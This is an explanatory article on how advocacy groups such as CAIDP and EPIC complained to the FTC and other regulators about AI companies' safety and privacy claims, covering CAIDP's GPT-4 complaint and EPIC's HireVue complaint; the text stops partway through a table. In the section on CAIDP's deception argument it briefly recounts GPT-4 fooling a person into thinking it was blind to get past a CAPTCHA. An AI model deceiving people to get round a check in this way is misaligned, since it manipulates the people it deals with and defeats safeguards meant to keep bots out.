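# Advocacy Group Complaints to Regulators About Deceptive AI Safety Practices

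## How complaints to consumer-protection regulators work

In an advocacy complaint about AI safety, a nonprofit group asks a government agency to investigate an AI company whose conduct, the group alleges, does not match its public statements about safety. Groups in the United States have filed such complaints since 2019, and more often since 2023. They send them mainly to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection and competition agency, and to state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers. The groups rely mostly on general consumer-protection law, which applies to AI companies in the same way as to other sellers. The agency is free to ignore a complaint, and filing one does not start a court case.

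### Where the promises come from

Most of the promises at issue come from safety frameworks and system cards, though companies also make safety claims in advertisements, blog posts and testimony. A safety framework is a company's general policy on dangerous abilities. It covers which abilities the company tests its models for, such as helping to build biological weapons, which test results would cross a threshold, and what the company will then do, such as adding safeguards or holding the model back. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. A system card is the report that a company publishes with a particular model, describing the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added.

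A watchdog, meaning a nonprofit that checks companies against their published commitments, can compare a company's safety framework with its system card. If the framework commits the company to a test and the system card has no result for it, the watchdog can ask about the gap. Companies wrote these documents voluntarily for years, until California's SB 53 began requiring the largest developers to publish and follow a framework in January 2026. Because system cards are candid, they can also supply evidence for a complaint. The law firm O'Melveny's *Advocacy Group Files Complaint Urging FTC to Halt GPT-4* (2023) notes that the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a nonprofit, drew much of the evidence for its 2023 complaint about GPT-4 from OpenAI's own warnings.

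### Deception, tried on one promise

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Deception and unfairness have separate legal tests, and a complainant can allege either or both.

The *Policy Statement on Deception*, a letter to Congress that the FTC (1983) adopted over two dissents, provides the working definition of deception. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

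A hypothetical company states on its website, "We test every model before release." It then releases an updated model without running its usual tests for dangerous abilities. What would an advocacy group have to establish in a complaint to a regulator?

An advocacy group would have to show that the company made the claim and that the claim was untrue. The first is easy to prove because the claim is on the company's website. The second is harder because the evidence is inside the company, and outsiders usually have only a missing system card, a leak or a former employee to rely on. The company could also dispute the wording. If it said it tests every new model, for example, it could argue that an update is not a new "model" or that an afternoon of automated checks is a "test". But the FTC considers the overall impression a claim leaves, and if reasonable people could interpret it in two ways,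 one of them false, the seller is responsible for the false one. A qualification in small print may not be enough to correct a misleading headline. No one has to prove that the claim fooled an actual customer, only that it was likely to mislead.

The invented sentence is good material for a complaint because someone can check it. "We care deeply about safety" would be much worse. The FTC generally leaves alone obvious exaggeration ("puffery") that ordinary people do not take seriously, and honest opinions whose limits consumers understand. "Our safest model yet" falls in between. It is phrased as an opinion, but the FTC can act on an opinion if the speaker does not honestly hold it or if listeners reasonably take it as a statement of fact.

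It also matters whether a company is describing its current practice or promising future action. "We test" is false if the company does not test, but a company that breaks a promise such as "We will test" can reply that it meant the promise and later changed its mind. The 1983 statement lists failure to perform promised services as a deceptive practice, but its explanation refers to services promised under a warranty or contract. A voluntary safety framework is not obviously a warranty or a contract, so a complaint about a broken framework commitment has a less certain basis than one about a false description.

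The FTC judges a claim by how a reasonable consumer would understand it, so a seller is not responsible for every odd reading. The FTC's 1983 statement quotes an older decision whose example is a customer who believes that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. When a seller aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC asks how an ordinary member of that group would understand it. For example, it reads a claim aimed at children differently from a drug advertisement aimed at doctors. The most likely readers of an AI company's long safety framework are researchers, journalists and officials, so the company can argue that no consumer relied on a promise in it. An advocacy group can answer that argument much more easily if the same promise appears on the chatbot's sign-up page.

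A complainant has to do little to establish materiality. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it treats claims that significantly involve health or safety the same way. The group does not have to prove separately that anyone was harmed, since in the FTC's view "injury and materiality are different names for the same concept." The FTC justifies the presumption for express claims with a Supreme Court remark that a business would hardly promote a claim unless it thought customers cared. That reasoning is weaker for a policy document that a company wrote for governments than for a product page.

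### Unfairness, on the same facts

An unfairness claim concerns whether releasing the untested model was unfair, regardless of the promise. Under the statutory test, set out in the FTC's overview of its powers (2025), a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

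Many AI safety complaints would struggle to show substantial injury. In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the FTC ruled out trivial and "merely speculative" harms and wrote that emotional effects will not ordinarily be enough. It accepted unwarranted health and safety risks, and added in a footnote that a small harm to many people, or a significant risk of concrete harm, may be substantial. A group that can document a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice is therefore well placed to meet this test, but one worried that a future model might help cause a catastrophe has to persuade the agency that the risk is significant and the harm concrete before any harm has occurred.

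Complainants can more easily show that users could not reasonably avoid the harm. Users cannot test a large AI model for dangerous abilities themselves, and the FTC conceded in 1980 that hiring independent experts to test products may cost an individual too much to be practicable. It is less clear whether the harm would outweigh the benefits. The FTC considers the benefits of the practice and the burdens of any remedy, including weaker incentives to innovate, which an AI company would certainly emphasize. Still, an unfairness claim has one large advantage for complainants, which is that it can reach a company that never promised anything.

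### From complaint to order

*Nonadjudicative Procedures* (2023), the part of the Code of Federal Regulations that contains the FTC's rules of practice, allows anyone to complain by web form, by telephone, or by sending a signed statement with whatever supporting information they have. The rules require no particular format, but in practice advocacy groups write long documents that resemble lawsuits, with numbered paragraphs and a list of the orders they want. The complainant does not become a party to any proceeding that follows, and the FTC acts only in the public interest, not to settle private disputes.

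FTC officials then decide whether to investigate. The heads of the agency's consumer-protection bureau and regional offices have limited authority to open investigations themselves. A public complaint can prompt an investigation, but so can the President, Congress, other agencies and the courts, and the FTC can also start one on its own initiative. This makes it hard for a group to prove later that its complaint was the cause.

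The FTC's rule on complaints does not require it to reply. CAIDP's *In the Matter of OPEN AI* (2023) reports that seven weeks after the group filed its complaint about GPT-4, one of its fellows told the commissioners at an open meeting that the FTC had not even acknowledged it. Investigations are normally confidential, so outsiders cannot tell from such silence whether staff discarded a complaint or opened a serious inquiry, sometimes for years. The FTC may confirm an investigation if the company has already disclosed it in a press release or public filing, or if the commissioners decide that the public interest calls for it.

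If the FTC needs to compel a company to cooperate with an investigation, it issues a civil investigative demand. Like a subpoena, the demand can require documents and testimony, but it can also require written reports and answers to questions. The company has to meet FTC staff within 14 days to discuss compliance, and it can petition the full Commission to narrow or cancel the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce the demand. Section 6(b) of the Act also lets the FTC order companies to answer questions for a general study of an industry. Such an order does not mean that the FTC suspects the recipient of breaking the law.

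To bring charges in its own administrative process, the Commission needs "reason to believe" that someone is breaking or has broken the law. The FTC calls the charging document a "complaint", the same word used for the letters that advocacy groups send. The company can settle by accepting a consent order, which binds it to terms without an admission of liability. The FTC puts the proposed order out for public comment, usually for 30 days, before deciding whether to make it final. If the company contests the charges instead, the case goes to trial before an administrative law judge. The decision can then be appealed to the full Commission, and after that to a federal court of appeals.

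The FTC can instead ask a federal court directly for an injunction, an order to stop. Orders by either route can include "fencing-in" terms, which go beyond the violation to keep the company from working around the ban. O'Melveny's lawyers expected any relief within the FTC's power to take considerable time, and they doubted that the agency had authority for everything CAIDP wanted, which included a halt to further commercial deployment of GPT.

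### Why a first violation usually brings no fine

A company that deceives consumers for the first time normally pays no civil penalty under Section 5. *What Can You Buy for $51,744*, a post by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, explains that the FTC can seek penalties when an advertiser breaks an FTC rule or a consent order, but not normally for deceptive advertising alone. The maximum for violating a final order is now $53,088 per violation, according to the eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*. The invented company's first untested release would therefore probably lead to an order to be truthful about testing, and the company would face fines if it did the same thing again.

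A first breach usually carries no penalty, but some statutes, such as the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, allow penalties from the first breach. The FTC can also seek penalties from a company that knowingly does what the agency has already condemned in a litigated case against another company. A settlement with that other company would not be enough.

Refunds are separate from fines, and in 2021 the FTC lost the ability to seek them under Section 13(b) of the Act. That section mentions only injunctions, but for decades the FTC had also used it to ask courts to make defendants return money, and lower courts mostly agreed. In one such case, a court ordered Scott Tucker, who ran payday-lending companies, to pay $1.27 billion. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously overturned that award in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021). It reasoned that an injunction concerns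 future conduct, and that Congress would not have attached careful conditions to refunds in Section 19 if the FTC could already get them without meeting any.

The FTC can still seek refunds through Section 19, but this route is slower. As described in the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the FTC must first complete an administrative case and obtain a final order. It must then sue in federal court and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent, which is a much higher standard than showing that a statement was likely to mislead. Refunds may also be small when the people who relied on a safety promise were using a free chatbot.

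### Asking for a rule instead

A group can also petition the FTC for a rule that would bind a whole industry, and the agency must handle petitions differently from complaints. Under the FTC's *Procedures for Responding to Petitions for Rulemaking* (2021), the petitioner must supply the text of the proposed rule and the facts and legal argument behind it, including any known facts that weaken its case. If the petition meets the requirements, the FTC gives it a docket number and names a contact at the agency. It then publishes a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and takes public comments for 30 days. If the FTC denies the petition, it must make the decision public and notify the petitioner.

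The petition procedure is in regular use. For example, the FTC (2026) invited comments on a petition from one individual, Andrew Gonzalez. But the FTC has no deadline for deciding on a petition, and publishing one does not mean the agency approves of it. Writing a rule is also slow, because the FTC must have reason to believe that the practice is prevalent and must offer informal hearings with some cross-examination. If a group's petition succeeds, a company that knowingly breaks the resulting rule is liable for civil penalties on its first offense, even without an earlier order against it.

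### Going to the states

If the FTC does not act on a group's complaint, the group cannot sue the company under Section 5 of the FTC Act. In the leading case, *Holloway v. Bristol-Myers Corporation* (1973), consumers tried to bring such a suit, and the D.C. Circuit held that only the FTC can enforce the Act.

State attorneys general face fewer restrictions than the FTC. They enforce their own states' consumer-protection statutes, many of which resemble Section 5 of the FTC Act, and can often seek civil penalties for a first violation. They also supervise charities, which matters for a company like OpenAI that began as a nonprofit.

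California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) comes up more often than any other state statute because so many AI companies are headquartered there. It bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The word "unlawful" makes it unusually broad, since a business that breaks almost any other law in the course of trade also violates the UCL. The attorney general and certain local prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation without an earlier order. Private parties can sue only if they lost money or property because of the practice. They can win an injunction or their money back, but not damages.

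## The Center for AI and Digital Policy's 2023 complaint about GPT-4

On March 30, 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released its GPT-4 language model, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) asked the FTC to investigate the company and stop further commercial releases of the model. CAIDP is a Washington nonprofit that trains AI policy specialists and reviews countries' AI policies. Its 46-page complaint, *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023), described GPT-4 as "biased, deceptive, and a risk to privacy and public safety." CAIDP also objected that OpenAI had released the model without an independent assessment.

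The day before, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. CAIDP's president, Marc Rotenberg, signed it. The letter asked for a pause in training, but CAIDP cited it as a call to suspend the deployment of such models, which it said was "precisely the focus" of its own complaint. CAIDP had announced on March 20 that it would file a complaint, so the filing was not a reaction to the letter.

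### The harms and the evidence for them

CAIDP sorted the alleged harms under eight headings: bias, children's safety, consumer protection, cybersecurity, deception, privacy, transparency and public safety. It did no testing of its own. Under most headings it quoted OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 and added warnings from researchers, officials and journalists.

The complaint's section on bias is typical of the document. OpenAI had written in the system card that GPT-4 could reinforce biases, including "harmful stereotypical and demeaning associations for certain marginalized groups." CAIDP quoted this, along with an academic paper on how models learn prejudice from text on the web, and concluded that OpenAI had released the model "with full knowledge of these risks." CAIDP gave no example of a biased answer from GPT-4.

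On cybersecurity, OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4 might make some steps of a cyberattack cheaper, such as writing phishing emails. CAIDP added a new report from Europol, the EU's police agency, and findings by the security company Check Point that criminals were already writing malicious tools with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The Check Point findings are among the complaint's few pieces of evidence of misuse that had already happened. CAIDP presented them as evidence about GPT-4, although Check Point published them in January 2023, before GPT-4 was on sale. Its evidence on extremist propaganda was a 2020 study of GPT-3.

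The evidence on children came mostly from a letter by Senator Michael Bennet. It described a test in which Snapchat's My AI advised researchers posing as a 13-year-old girl on how to lie to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. CAIDP did not explain how My AI related to GPT-4. It criticized OpenAI directly for giving no details in the system card of any safety checks or protections for children. On consumer protection, CAIDP relied almost entirely on the European consumer group BEUC, which had asked on Twitter what would stop a chatbot from giving bad investment advice or scoring borrowers unfairly. These questions were reasonable, but they concerned uses that might come later.

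The privacy section contains the strongest evidence. Ten days before the complaint, a bug in ChatGPT had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations, and OpenAI had to switch off the chat history feature. CAIDP also cited a researcher who had described a way to take over someone's account and see their billing information. The rest of the section is weaker. Much of it concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which the FTC does not enforce. CAIDP also wrote that OpenAI appeared "entirely unaware of the GDPR," although two paragraphs earlier it had quoted OpenAI's terms of use on how business customers should handle data covered by the GDPR.

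CAIDP objected that OpenAI had withheld GPT-4's size, training data and training methods, so outside researchers could not test the model properly or predict its harms. O'Melveny's lawyers found it noteworthy that CAIDP made this criticism while quoting extensively from two reports OpenAI had published about the model.

The complaint's public safety section describes OpenAI's concern that releasing GPT-4 might speed up a race among AI developers and lower safety standards. Expert forecasters recruited by the company to study the question predicted that waiting another six months and publicizing the release more quietly would reduce the risk. CAIDP stressed that OpenAI had acknowledged the danger and released GPT-4 anyway. The group also quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the possibility of losing control of AI, but conceded that existential risk is outside the FTC's legal authority.

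CAIDP asked the FTC to halt further commercial deployment of GPT models and require independent assessments before any new deployment and throughout a product's life. It also asked for a public system for reporting incidents involving GPT-4, similar to the FTC's system for reporting fraud, and for a rule setting baseline standards for generative AI.

### The missing false statement

CAIDP did not identify a specific safety claim by OpenAI in its complaint and show that it was false. Its section on deception uses the word differently from the FTC, which asks whether a seller's claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead its customers. CAIDP argued that the FTC should treat the false answers usually called "hallucinations" as deception, and it cited a paper from the AI company DeepMind that describes a model as deceiving users when its output causes a false belief. It also gave the example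 of GPT-4 tricking a person into thinking it was blind in order to get past a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out bots.

The two senses might be compatible. The FTC does not have to prove that a seller meant to mislead anyone, so one could argue that selling a product that confidently gives false answers is a misleading practice. CAIDP cited no case for that theory. OpenAI could also have made the obvious reply that it had told people the model makes things up, since CAIDP's best evidence, the statement that GPT-4 "maintains a tendency to make up facts", came from OpenAI itself.

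CAIDP could have answered that hardly anyone reads a system card before using a chatbot, and that a warning there does not correct a misleading impression elsewhere. That argument required CAIDP to identify the misleading impression. It came closest in a paragraph on GPT-4's exam results, though these were claims about ability rather than safety. OpenAI had promoted the model's scores on professional tests, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that some test questions may have been in the training data, which would inflate the scores. Elsewhere in the complaint, CAIDP cited case law that a claim is deceptive if the seller lacks a "reasonable basis" for it. That rule suits the exam scores well, because a published score is a factual claim about a product, but CAIDP never applied it to them. It did not quote a single score, and Narayanan and Kapoor had written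 only that OpenAI "may have" tested the model on its training data.

CAIDP also quoted OpenAI's statement, on its ChatGPT web page, that the dialogue format "makes it possible" for the chatbot to admit mistakes and reject inappropriate requests. OpenAI did not promise there that ChatGPT would always refuse, and it listed the chatbot's limitations on the same page, including "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers." A user who received a harmful answer might still feel misled. A former White House adviser gave another possible example of deception, the three dots that ChatGPT displays while composing a reply, which make it look as if a person is typing. The FTC had warned companies in 2020 not to mislead customers about whether they are dealing with a chatbot, but the dots are weak evidence of this because people who open ChatGPT already know it is one.

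The complaint mentions two statements that were more promising grounds for a deception claim, but only as background. OpenAI ended its technical report on GPT-4 by calling the model "a significant step towards broadly useful and safely deployed AI systems." This is the closest thing to a safety claim in the document, and CAIDP did not dispute it, perhaps because the FTC would probably treat it as an opinion. CAIDP also noted that OpenAI had committed to principles including "long-term safety" before it took outside investment and became more commercial, but did not allege that OpenAI had broken that commitment.

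### Why unfairness fits better

An unfairness claim requires likely injury that is substantial, not reasonably avoidable and not outweighed by benefits, but it does not require a false statement. OpenAI's disclosures are much more useful to a complainant here, because a company can hardly dismiss a risk as imaginary after describing it in its own system card. A disclosure that protects a company from a deception claim can therefore become evidence for an unfairness claim. This unfortunately gives companies a reason to publish less, since CAIDP would have had far less to quote from a company that disclosed nothing.

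CAIDP alleged unfairness and quoted the three-part test twice, but never applied the parts to the facts. Most of its evidence on injury concerned what GPT-4 could do. CAIDP named no consumer who had lost money or suffered physical harm, and apart from the privacy bug, it offered little evidence that any of the harms had reached ordinary users.

A user who has read OpenAI's warning can avoid some harm by checking important answers elsewhere, but the recipient of a phishing email written with GPT-4 has seen no warning and agreed to nothing. CAIDP came close to this point when it criticized OpenAI's usage policy, which required businesses offering the models for medical, financial or legal purposes to give their users a disclaimer. CAIDP called this an unconscionable attempt to avoid responsibility for known risks. It also quoted an FTC post, published ten days before the complaint, in which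 agency staff wrote that warning customers about misuse was "hardly sufficient to deter bad actors" and that companies should build in durable safeguards. This is probably the complaint's strongest legal argument, because it rebuts OpenAI's best defense, that it had warned everyone.

CAIDP did not weigh GPT-4's benefits. The FTC would have had to weigh them before it could find the release unfair, and it would have needed an especially strong case to justify taking a popular product off the market.

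### AI principles as "established public policies"

CAIDP's other main legal argument relied on two international sets of AI principles. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted the OECD AI Principles in 2019 with the support of the United States. Under one of these principles, AI systems should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk." The Universal Guidelines for AI date from a 2018 conference of privacy regulators in Brussels, and more than 300 experts and 70 organizations have endorsed them. Under the guidelines, an institution should deploy an AI system only after adequately evaluating its risks and benefits, and should shut it down if humans can no longer control it.

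CAIDP asserted that both documents are "established public policies" within the meaning of the FTC Act's unfairness provision. That provision allows the FTC to consider such policies along with all other evidence, but they may not be a primary basis for finding a practice unfair. CAIDP quoted this restriction only in a footnote. In the main text it wrote that the Commission "is expected to consider" established public policies, although the statute's word is "may."

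The OECD principles have the stronger case for being established public policy, since the US government and the G20 countries formally endorsed them. But under the FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness, when the agency relies heavily on public policy, that policy should come from formal sources such as statutes and court decisions, and an OECD recommendation is neither. The case for the Universal Guidelines is very weak, because CAIDP listed experts and organizations that had endorsed them, but no government. CAIDP also undermined its own argument by introducing both documents as "emerging norms," which implies that they were not yet established.

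Even if the FTC accepted both documents, they would add little. The principles are broad, and CAIDP did not explain which principle each of OpenAI's alleged failures violated. The documents could support a finding of unfairness that already had good evidence of injury, but they could not make up for missing evidence.

The same is true of the FTC's own guidance on AI, which CAIDP discussed at length and accused OpenAI of violating. The standard CAIDP quoted most prominently, that AI should be "transparent, explainable, fair, and empirically sound," comes from a 2020 post by the head of the agency's consumer-protection bureau. Such posts show what the FTC cares about but do not bind companies, as the law firm Mintz pointed out in *The FTC's Investigation of OpenAI* (2023). The FTC would still have to prove a violation of Section 5.

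### From silence to a leaked demand

On the day CAIDP filed, BEUC, an umbrella group for 46 consumer organizations in 32 countries, urged EU and national authorities to investigate ChatGPT and similar chatbots. Its deputy director general, Ursula Pachl, argued that consumers could not wait years for the EU's planned AI Act to take effect. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT faces U.S. FTC complaint*, reported that BEUC hoped product-safety and consumer regulators would act, as well as privacy authorities. A Berlin technology lawyer told Meyer there was "no chance" of EU-level regulators acting while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act. OpenAI had not responded to Meyer's request for comment by publication.

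The FTC had still not replied to CAIDP by May 18, when Christabel Randolph, a CAIDP fellow, asked the commissioners whether the agency had opened an investigation and, if not, whether it would. She reminded them that the FTC had publicly announced its investigation of Facebook after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained data on millions of users.

CAIDP filed a supplement to its complaint on July 10. According to CAIDP's summary, the supplement described investigations and legal proceedings against OpenAI in nine countries, including Italy, Canada and Japan, and added new concerns such as risks to democracy. The group complained again that the FTC had not acknowledged its complaint. CIO Dive quoted CAIDP's warning that the FTC's silence on OpenAI "raises substantial concerns" about the agency.

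Three days later, *The Washington Post* published a leaked copy of a civil investigative demand that the FTC had sent to OpenAI. Mintz counted 49 inquiries and requests for 17 classes of documents. The FTC wanted to know whether OpenAI had engaged in unfair or deceptive practices relating to privacy and data security or to "risks of harm to consumers, including reputational harm."

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the leak did "not help build trust." In a September letter to the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, objected to the demand itself (Senate Commerce Committee, 2023). Cruz argued that the FTC was trying to regulate AI without authority from Congress and that its questions about bias and misinformation threatened protected speech. He also asked what evidence the agency had that OpenAI had violated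 Section 5. But by his own account of the law, the FTC needs only reason to believe that a company has evidence of an unfair or deceptive practice to issue a demand.

In November 2023 CAIDP filed a second supplement, a 37-page document urging the FTC to move the investigation forward and order safeguards for ChatGPT. It reported enforcement actions abroad, new problems with the chatbot, and what CAIDP called "OpenAI's failure to uphold commitments." The last point brought the case closer to a conventional deception claim than the original complaint had been, because the FTC can compare a company's commitments with its conduct. CAIDP did not specify which commitments it meant when it announced the filing.

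### Did the complaint lead to the demand?

CAIDP said on its website that the FTC's demand "closely traces" the issues in CAIDP's complaint and July supplement. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms* and ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View* also describe the demand in detail, as Mintz did. Based on the three law firms' accounts, the FTC's questions correspond to the headings of the March complaint as follows.

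| Heading in the complaint | Related questions in the FTC's demand | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Complaints about harms listed in the GPT-4 system card, which include bias | Partial |
| Children's safety | None mentioned by the three firms | None apparent |
| Consumer protection | Research on how well consumers understand the products | Slight |
| Cybersecurity | Attacks on the models, security of plugins and outside software connections | Partial; CAIDP worried more about criminals using GPT-4 |
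| Deception | Advertising and public statements about capability and accuracy; false statements about real people | Partial; CAIDP concentrated on false answers in general |
| Privacy | Personal data in training, deletion requests, the March 2023 bug | Strong |
| Transparency | Sources and vetting of training data, how OpenAI retrains models | Strong |
| Public safety | Risk assessment before release, complaints about harms listed in the system card | Partial |

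The FTC's inquiry overlapped with CAIDP's complaint, but less than CAIDP's description suggests. The FTC singled out reputational harm and asked in detail how OpenAI handled false or disparaging statements about individuals, including how it decided who was a public figure. CAIDP's March complaint contains no allegation about such statements. The FTC also asked for all of OpenAI's advertisements and public statements about what its products could do, and for its disclosures of their limitations. Frankfurt Kurnit's lawyers found this focus on marketing "particularly striking." CAIDP had not identified a misleading claim by OpenAI, but FTC staff could look for one in these documents.

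The similarities also have other explanations. CAIDP and the FTC both used the GPT-4 system card, and the FTC asked OpenAI about complaints involving the "safety challenges" described there. Both were interested in the March 2023 privacy bug, which had been in the news. CAIDP had organized much of its legal argument around the FTC's AI guidance, so some of the resemblance may simply show that CAIDP knew the agency's interests.

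The March complaint may well have contributed to the FTC's investigation of OpenAI, but the public evidence does not show that the FTC would have acted differently without it. Rothwell Figg's *FTC Launches Investigation into OpenAI* noted that the investigation came "on the heels of" the July supplement, but also after several class-action lawsuits against OpenAI over privacy and intellectual property. The supplement is an unlikely cause, because FTC staff would have needed to draft a 20-page demand, get it approved and send it within three days. The March complaint came early enough to have had an influence. However, the FTC had been hinting at such action for years, as LexBlog's *FTC Launches Anticipated Investigation of OpenAI Inc* (2023) pointed out, and Khan had argued for regulating AI in *The New York Times* in May.

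### No public outcome

By December 2026, more than three years after the leak, the FTC had published no charges against OpenAI, no consent order and no closing letter in its 2023 investigation. That reveals little about the merits because, as ArentFox Schiff's lawyers explained, many FTC investigations end without enforcement, and the agency only sometimes publishes a closing letter. The FTC sent OpenAI a new subpoena in 2026, as reported in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), but as part of an investigation it had launched that summer.

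### Italy's ban and its annulled fine

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, acted much faster than the FTC. It opened a case on its own initiative after press reports of the March 20 bug (Garante, 2024). On March 30, the day CAIDP filed in Washington, it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban on April 11, after OpenAI provided information and offered to cooperate, and ordered the company to make changes and run a public information campaign. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had not identified a legal basis for training its models on personal data, had failed to report the bug to the Garante, and had no system for checking users' ages. The Garante did not have to show that OpenAI had made a false promise for any of these findings, because the GDPR imposes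 the duties directly.

Rome's civil court, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), annulled the fine on March 18, 2026, after suspending it in March 2025 on condition that OpenAI guarantee the full amount. The court decided the case on jurisdiction. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU base takes the lead on cross-border cases. Ireland's regulator formally recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that base in February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante began formal proceedings. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before then, but the court held that it should have transferred the unfinished case to Ireland. The ruling also canceled a second, six-month media campaign that the Garante had ordered along with the fine. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had violated the GDPR, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are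 being gamed* emphasized.

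## The Electronic Privacy Information Center's complaints about HireVue and OpenAI

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington nonprofit founded in 1994 to work on privacy and civil liberties, filed a complaint with the FTC about HireVue on November 6, 2019, more than three years before CAIDP wrote to the agency about GPT-4. HireVue was a Utah company whose software scored job applicants from recorded video interviews. EPIC asked the FTC to act against the company over a specific statement that EPIC called false. On October 29, 2024, EPIC filed a second and much longer complaint, about OpenAI.

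### HireVue's denial

Job applicants using HireVue answered set questions in front of a webcam. The software analyzed their words, voices and facial movements, and gave the employer scores estimating traits such as "emotional intelligence" and "cognitive ability." Applicants did not see their scores. According to EPIC's web page on the case, *In re HireVue*, the company said that facial expressions made up 10% to 30% of a score.

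HireVue also told applicants it did not use "facial recognition technology or track facial features for identity recognition purposes." EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) compared this statement with the FTC's definition of facial recognition, which includes technology that analyzes a face to predict expressions or emotions. HireVue's software did that, so EPIC argued the company had no reasonable basis for its denial.

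HireVue explained that its systems did not try to identify anyone, according to The Washington Post's *Rights group files federal complaint against AI-hiring firm HireVue* (2019). The end of the disputed sentence supports that explanation. EPIC quoted the full sentence in its complaint, but its case page ends the quotation after "facial recognition technology," which makes the denial look more absolute than it was.

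The full sentence is still ambiguous, because "for identity recognition purposes" could limit the whole denial or only the part about tracking features. An applicant could easily have concluded that the software ignored faces, and the FTC interprets such ambiguity against the seller. But HireVue disclosed elsewhere that it analyzed facial expressions, which might have corrected that impression. The FTC's technical definition also does not establish how an ordinary job applicant would understand the term. EPIC had a reasonable deception claim, though a less obvious one than its web page suggests.

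EPIC cited its own success with Facebook as a precedent. In April 2018, EPIC and other consumer groups had complained about Facebook's scanning of faces in photos, and in July 2019 the FTC found that the company had misrepresented how much control users had over their facial data. But the FTC also found that Facebook had violated a 2011 consent order, and HireVue was under no such order.

EPIC also alleged unfairness, arguing that secret scoring invaded applicants' privacy and kept some of them from getting work, that they could not opt out, and that employers had other ways to evaluate people. It described rejected applicants as losing "opportunities to contract" with companies, probably because Section 5's unfairness test protects consumers and job applicants buy nothing from HireVue. EPIC overstated how widely the assessments were used when it wrote that 700 companies relied on them. Kahn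 (2021) reported in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* that only about 20% of HireVue's roughly 700 customers used its predictive scoring.

The rest of EPIC's unfairness case was thin, consisting mostly of single-sentence assertions that HireVue had violated the OECD principles and the Universal Guidelines for AI, both of which CAIDP later cited. EPIC asked the FTC to stop the automatic scoring and make the algorithms public.

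### Why HireVue dropped facial analysis

HireVue stopped using facial analysis in March 2020, four months after the complaint, but did not announce this until January 2021, according to SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*. In its headline about the news, EPIC (2021) described HireVue as "Facing FTC Complaint From EPIC."

HireVue said it had "proactively removed" the feature from new assessments because software had become better at analyzing language, so the video images no longer added much. The company's figures support this. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told Kahn that nonverbal data usually contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. HireVue had attributed 10% to 30% of the score to facial expressions, but that is a different measure. Zuloaga told SHRM that what people say and what their faces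 do usually align closely. Facial expressions could therefore account for a good part of the score while adding almost no information beyond the words.

HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, also acknowledged the pressure, saying of facial analysis in Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021), "It was adding some value for customers, but it wasn't worth the concern."

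EPIC's complaint was only one source of that concern. *The Washington Post* had published a critical investigation of HireVue two weeks before EPIC filed, and in January 2020 Illinois began requiring employers to tell applicants how AI video interviews worked. Academics and members of Congress were also criticizing hiring software. EPIC probably helped make facial analysis controversial, but HireVue might well have kept it if it had been useful. Even EPIC's senior counsel, John Davisson, told *Wired* that the decision to drop it was a surprise, because it had been a "keystone feature" of HireVue's marketing.

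HireVue gave EPIC only part of what it wanted. The company continued to score applicants' speech, and Parker told SHRM that publishing the algorithms would not be helpful because there were thousands of customized models. HireVue denied doing anything illegal.

The Washington Post reported that the FTC declined to comment on the complaint. The FTC took no public action against HireVue. In February 2020, EPIC petitioned the agency for rules on the commercial use of AI.

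Job applicants later sued HireVue themselves, filing *Deyerler v. HireVue, Inc* in January 2022. They relied on an Illinois law that regulates the collection of biometric data such as facial geometry, so they did not need to show that HireVue had made a false statement. Workforce Bulletin described a later ruling in the case as raising new legal hurdles for employers that use software like HireVue's.

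### The statements EPIC challenged at OpenAI

By October 2024, the FTC had been investigating OpenAI for more than a year. EPIC believed the agency was concentrating on what OpenAI did to consumers directly, and wanted the investigation to also cover products that other companies built with OpenAI's models. EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) contains four main allegations of deception.

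| What OpenAI said | What EPIC set against it |
|---|---|
| Its models "do not contain or store copies of information that they learn from" and have no access to that information after training | Researchers had extracted training text from ChatGPT |
| It protects personal data with security measures (no quotation) | Some of the measures did not exist; EPIC did not say which |
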